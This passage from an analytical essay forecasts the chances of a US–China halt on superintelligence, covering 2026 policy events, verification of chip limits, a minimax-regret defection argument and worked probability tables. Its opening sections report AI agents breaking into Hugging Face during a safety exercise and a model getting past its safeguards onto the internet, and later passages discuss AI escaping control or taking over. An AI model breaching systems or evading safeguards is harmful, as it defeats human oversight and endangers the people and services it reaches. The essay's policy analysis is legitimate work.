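Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and add that people may also support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or the misuse of AI. Those fears can only partly replace the fear of extinction. A government worried about jobs has reason to slow AI down, but little reason to support a ban that may last for decades and that other states might have to enforce against countries that refuse to join.

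People who build AI became much more openly worried in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The same month, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he called for slower progress. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

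None of them endorsed a halt. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the employees asked for tools that would give governments the option to slow down. The companies' own actions have also been modest. As Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after a model got past its safeguards and onto the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones.

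Anthropic's delay is also partial, since smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Still, the company announced it 11 days after first selling shares to the public, when investors would have been watching closely for signs of slower growth. These pauses are good evidence that AI companies will give up some speed for safety, but weak evidence about a halt, which would require them to give up far more.

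### American and Chinese consent

President Trump is the most obvious obstacle to a halt. In September he and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. On 19 November he met President Xi in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

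Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with long prison sentences for executives who break it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will revive the bill in January. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections, but he can veto laws until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A halt before then would almost certainly require him to change his mind. Forecasters should therefore give Trump's views much of the weight if they expect superintelligence by 2028, but little if they expect it in 2040.

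China's position is harder to judge. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as the former American official Chris McGuire notes in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It therefore may not want to stop while it is second.

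The two governments have agreed on some small steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for alerting each other to dangerous AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In Shenzhen, Bessent said, the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the alert channel, each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

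Arms control has often started with small steps like these, and Scher and colleagues propose building up to a full agreement in the same way, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A forecaster should therefore count the dialogue as slightly favourable, but should not treat a halt as partly complete, because none of the dialogue's measures limits how capable AI may become.

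The attack on Hugging Face also tested how governments respond to a warning. It contributed to a burst of statements and company pauses, but it did not persuade Trump to accept binding limits. This outcome supports Soares's doubts about whether frightening accidents make governments act, though the attack hurt hardly anyone, and a deadly accident might have a much greater effect. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

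### Chips, checking and enforcement

Governments can control chips because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections. They consider it too risky to track only new chips, even if those soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips.

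Recent American export controls show that governments can do a lot to restrict AI chips, but that companies easily find ways around the rules. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule of 16 November that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Such rules make it easier to keep chips from countries outside an agreement but harder to get China into one, so the same policy can make one condition for a halt more likely and another less likely.

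To check that the other side is complying, inspectors would at first need a continuous presence at data centres, because with present technology they can't confirm what a chip is doing without physical access to it. They would also have to watch researchers, which Scher and colleagues think is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is a small start, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But evaluators inside a willing company could not find a secret government project.

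Some kinds of limit are also easier to check than others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, rather than cap computing power, Amodei would prefer to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. His approach targets the danger more directly, but a foreign inspector can count chips much more easily than test a model that its owner wants to hide.

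A halt needs fewer countries than the critic's list of ten. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They expect most states to follow the two powers, and propose export controls, sanctions and finally stronger measures against any that refused.

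People disagree about how long a halt must last. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues say five years might not be enough and want to prepare for decades. If a halt has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting two years, 60 percent of lasting ten, and 21 percent of lasting thirty. It could also collapse quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips, and a country that left might be able to resume advanced training before the others could stop it.

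These conditions share causes. Frightened governments will probably be more willing to accept inspectors, punish holdouts and keep the rules in force. Several conditions also become harder to meet the longer governments wait, as more countries acquire chips and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it might not be sufficient later.

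### The argument from secret defection

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a halt would not work even if leaders took the danger very seriously. Countries that expect to deal with each other indefinitely can cooperate because each knows that if it cheats now, the others may stop cooperating later. But the first country to build superintelligence might become too powerful to punish, and it might build it in secret. The whole world would notice a nuclear attack within minutes, while a programme to build superintelligence could look like ordinary research, or even safety research, until it succeeded.

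The essay then applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a player gets and what the best choice would have brought. A country that stops could lose everything to a secret violator, whereas one that cheats risks only punishment, so a country following the rule would cheat. The table gives invented values for one country, and only its first two rows follow the essay.

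| What would happen | Value of stopping | Value of cheating | Regret of stopping | Regret of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cheats, and whoever cheats best wins | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The rival stops and catches the cheat | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The rival stops, but the cheat's AI escapes control | 60 | −200 | 0 | 260 |

With only the first two rows, the greatest regret is 100 for stopping and 30 for cheating, so the rule favours cheating. Adding the last row raises the greatest regret of cheating to 260, so the rule then favours stopping. A commenter on the essay made the same objection, that the winner may be the AI itself.

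The essay answers that this makes the problem harder, because nobody can tell whether a rival is using its computers to make AI safe or to win. It also expects a halt to leave the field to the most reckless. That is a serious worry, because a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will ignore the last row. But it is only a reason to expect some cheating, and the essay makes the much stronger claim that no rational country could choose to stop.

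Minimax regret also ignores how likely each row is, so its recommendation is the same whether a rival has a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of cheating successfully. The paper uses it because nobody can know that chance, but governments often act without knowing. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 although he could not check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union did cheat, which supports the paper's fears about secrecy, but the example also shows that a government can give up a weapon without being able to check on its rival.

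On secrecy, the commenter proposed that nobody build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The author replied that AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, which a breakthrough could let someone reach with little computing power. Scher and colleagues agree that this could happen. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. They propose banning the research as well, but research is much harder to police than chips. This is probably the strongest technical reason to doubt that a halt could last for decades.

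It is also uncertain whether a small lead would bring decisive power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also questions the assumption that an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant would remain under its owner's control. An AI could be both strong enough to guarantee victory and obedient, and leaders who expect this have the strongest reason to cheat on a halt.

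### The separate question of harm

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". People can hold either objection without the other. Barnett thought a long pause was possible but would probably be harmful. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* takes the danger very seriously but argues that a halt cannot work.

Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The last two concern whether a halt would be good, not whether governments could agree to one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that he asserts these two more than he argues for them. The worry about authoritarian states applies to a halt that China ignores or breaks, but if a halt bound China, China would not build superintelligence first either.

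Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would have drawbacks even if it worked. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments could abuse their new powers over computing and research. They answer that the present course could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. A failed halt could also do harm, for example by pushing research into secret military projects with worse safeguards.

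Leaders who think a halt would be harmful are less likely to agree to one, and a forecaster should include that in the probability that they consent. Lowering the final probability further because a halt would be bad confuses whether a halt is desirable with whether it is likely.

### A worked estimate

The figures below are illustrative. The outcome is that the United States and China agree on limits that keep anyone from building superintelligence for ten years. The common factor is whether both governments come to believe, while there is still time, that superintelligence threatens their own survival. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they do.

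The governments could sign a treaty with inspections. Or they could sign nothing, and each could restrict its own companies as long as the other does the same, relying mainly on spying to check. These two routes do not overlap, because the second applies only if there is no treaty.

| Step, given those above | Treaty, if both are alarmed | Treaty, otherwise | Informal limits, if both are alarmed | Informal limits, otherwise |
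|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments agree | 50% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Each can check on the other | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Other countries comply | 80% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The limits last ten years | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| **All four** | **16.8%** | **0.1%** | **3.5%** | **0.05%** |

The chance of a ten-year halt is then:

0.3 × (16.8% + 3.5%) + 0.7 × (0.1% + 0.05%) = 6.2%

Someone who ignored the common factor would get a much lower figure. For the treaty route, the average odds of the four steps are 16.4, 56, 59 and 32 percent. Multiplying these by the 30 percent chance of alarm gives 0.5 percent, while the correct figure for that route is 5.1 percent. The result is ten times too low because the doubt about whether leaders will be alarmed is counted again in each step's odds.

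| Change to the inputs | Chance of a ten-year halt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| The informal route is impossible | 5.1% |
| The chance of alarm is 10% | 2.2% |
| The chance of alarm is 60% | 12% |
| If alarmed, the governments can verify a treaty only 35% of the time | 3.7% |
| Other countries comply only 10% of the time, in every column | 0.8% |
| Pessimistic figures throughout | 0.2% |
| Optimistic figures throughout | 29% |

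The pessimistic version has a 10 percent chance of alarm, no informal route, and probabilities of 25, 40, 50 and 30 percent for the treaty steps if both governments are alarmed. The optimistic version has a 60 percent chance of alarm and probabilities of 70, 90, 90 and 80 percent for those steps. Many people would consider either set reasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of more than 100. This tree therefore can't give a precise answer, but even the pessimistic result is more than 20,000 times the critic's estimate of one in ten million.

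The informal route matters more when a treaty is unlikely. Suppose alarm makes the two governments so suspicious that they sign a treaty only 10 percent of the time and that, as in the original figures, two fifths of the remaining cases lead to informal limits. The chance of a halt is then 3.0 percent with the informal route and 1.1 percent without it.

The United States could also improve safety by slowing its own AI development without China, though this would not be an international halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to copy and will probably slow down somewhat too. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own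 companies without an international agreement and probably keep its lead. That could delay advanced AI somewhat even if there were no chance of a halt.

A ten-year halt prevents a catastrophe only if researchers use the time well or governments extend the halt. If that happens in half the cases, the chance of preventing a catastrophe in this way is 3.1 percent. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 percent was for a long delay, which could happen without a complete halt, so it doesn't directly conflict with these figures.

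### What a low chance means for action

A plan can have a low chance of success and still be worth working on. When every step is required, increasing one step's chance raises the plan's chance by that increase multiplied by the chances of all the other steps. If a plan has three steps with chances of 20, 80 and 90 percent, its overall chance is 14.4 percent. Raising the 20 percent to 30 adds 7.2 percentage points, but raising the 80 percent to 90 adds only 1.8.

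In the worked estimate, the chance of alarm is the most valuable input to improve.

| Improvement of ten percentage points | Gain in the chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| Both governments become alarmed: 30% to 40% | 2.0 points |
| If alarmed, they sign a treaty: 50% to 60% | 0.8 points |
| If alarmed, each can verify the treaty: 70% to 80% | 0.7 points |
| If alarmed, other countries comply with the treaty: 80% to 90% | 0.6 points |

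Raising the chance of one step by ten percentage points may be much harder than raising the chance of another by the same amount. A few engineers might greatly improve inspections, while thousands of campaigners might fail to change a president's mind. In November, about a hundred people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for a treaty between the United States and China, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. It is hard to tell whether such protests influence either president.

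The value of each improvement depends on the other odds. If the chance of alarm is 10 percent instead of 30, the same improvement in inspections raises the chance of a halt by only a third as much. If better inspections also raise the chance that alarmed governments sign from 50 to 60 percent, the combined gain is about 1.7 percentage points. The tools that AI company employees asked for in July could therefore be worth developing before any government wants a halt. They would also help with a slowdown or a narrower agreement.

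If the critic's figures were right, with ten governments at 20 percent each, raising one of them to 30 percent would raise the chance of a halt by only about one in 20 million. Only something that changed many governments at once would be worth the effort, so someone who believes those figures should look for that or work on a different plan.

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction without a halt and a 4 percent chance with one. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.06 points. With eight billion people alive, that would save an average of 4.8 million lives. But suppose each failed attempt adds 0.1 points to the risk by driving research into secret projects. An attempt that raises the chance of a halt from 6.2 to 7.2 percent would still fail in 92.8 percent of cases. This would add about 0.09 points of risk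 on average, more than the 0.06 points removed, so the attempt would do more harm than good. A low chance of success is therefore a much stronger argument against a rushed treaty that might collapse than against research on inspections, which does little harm if nobody ever uses it.
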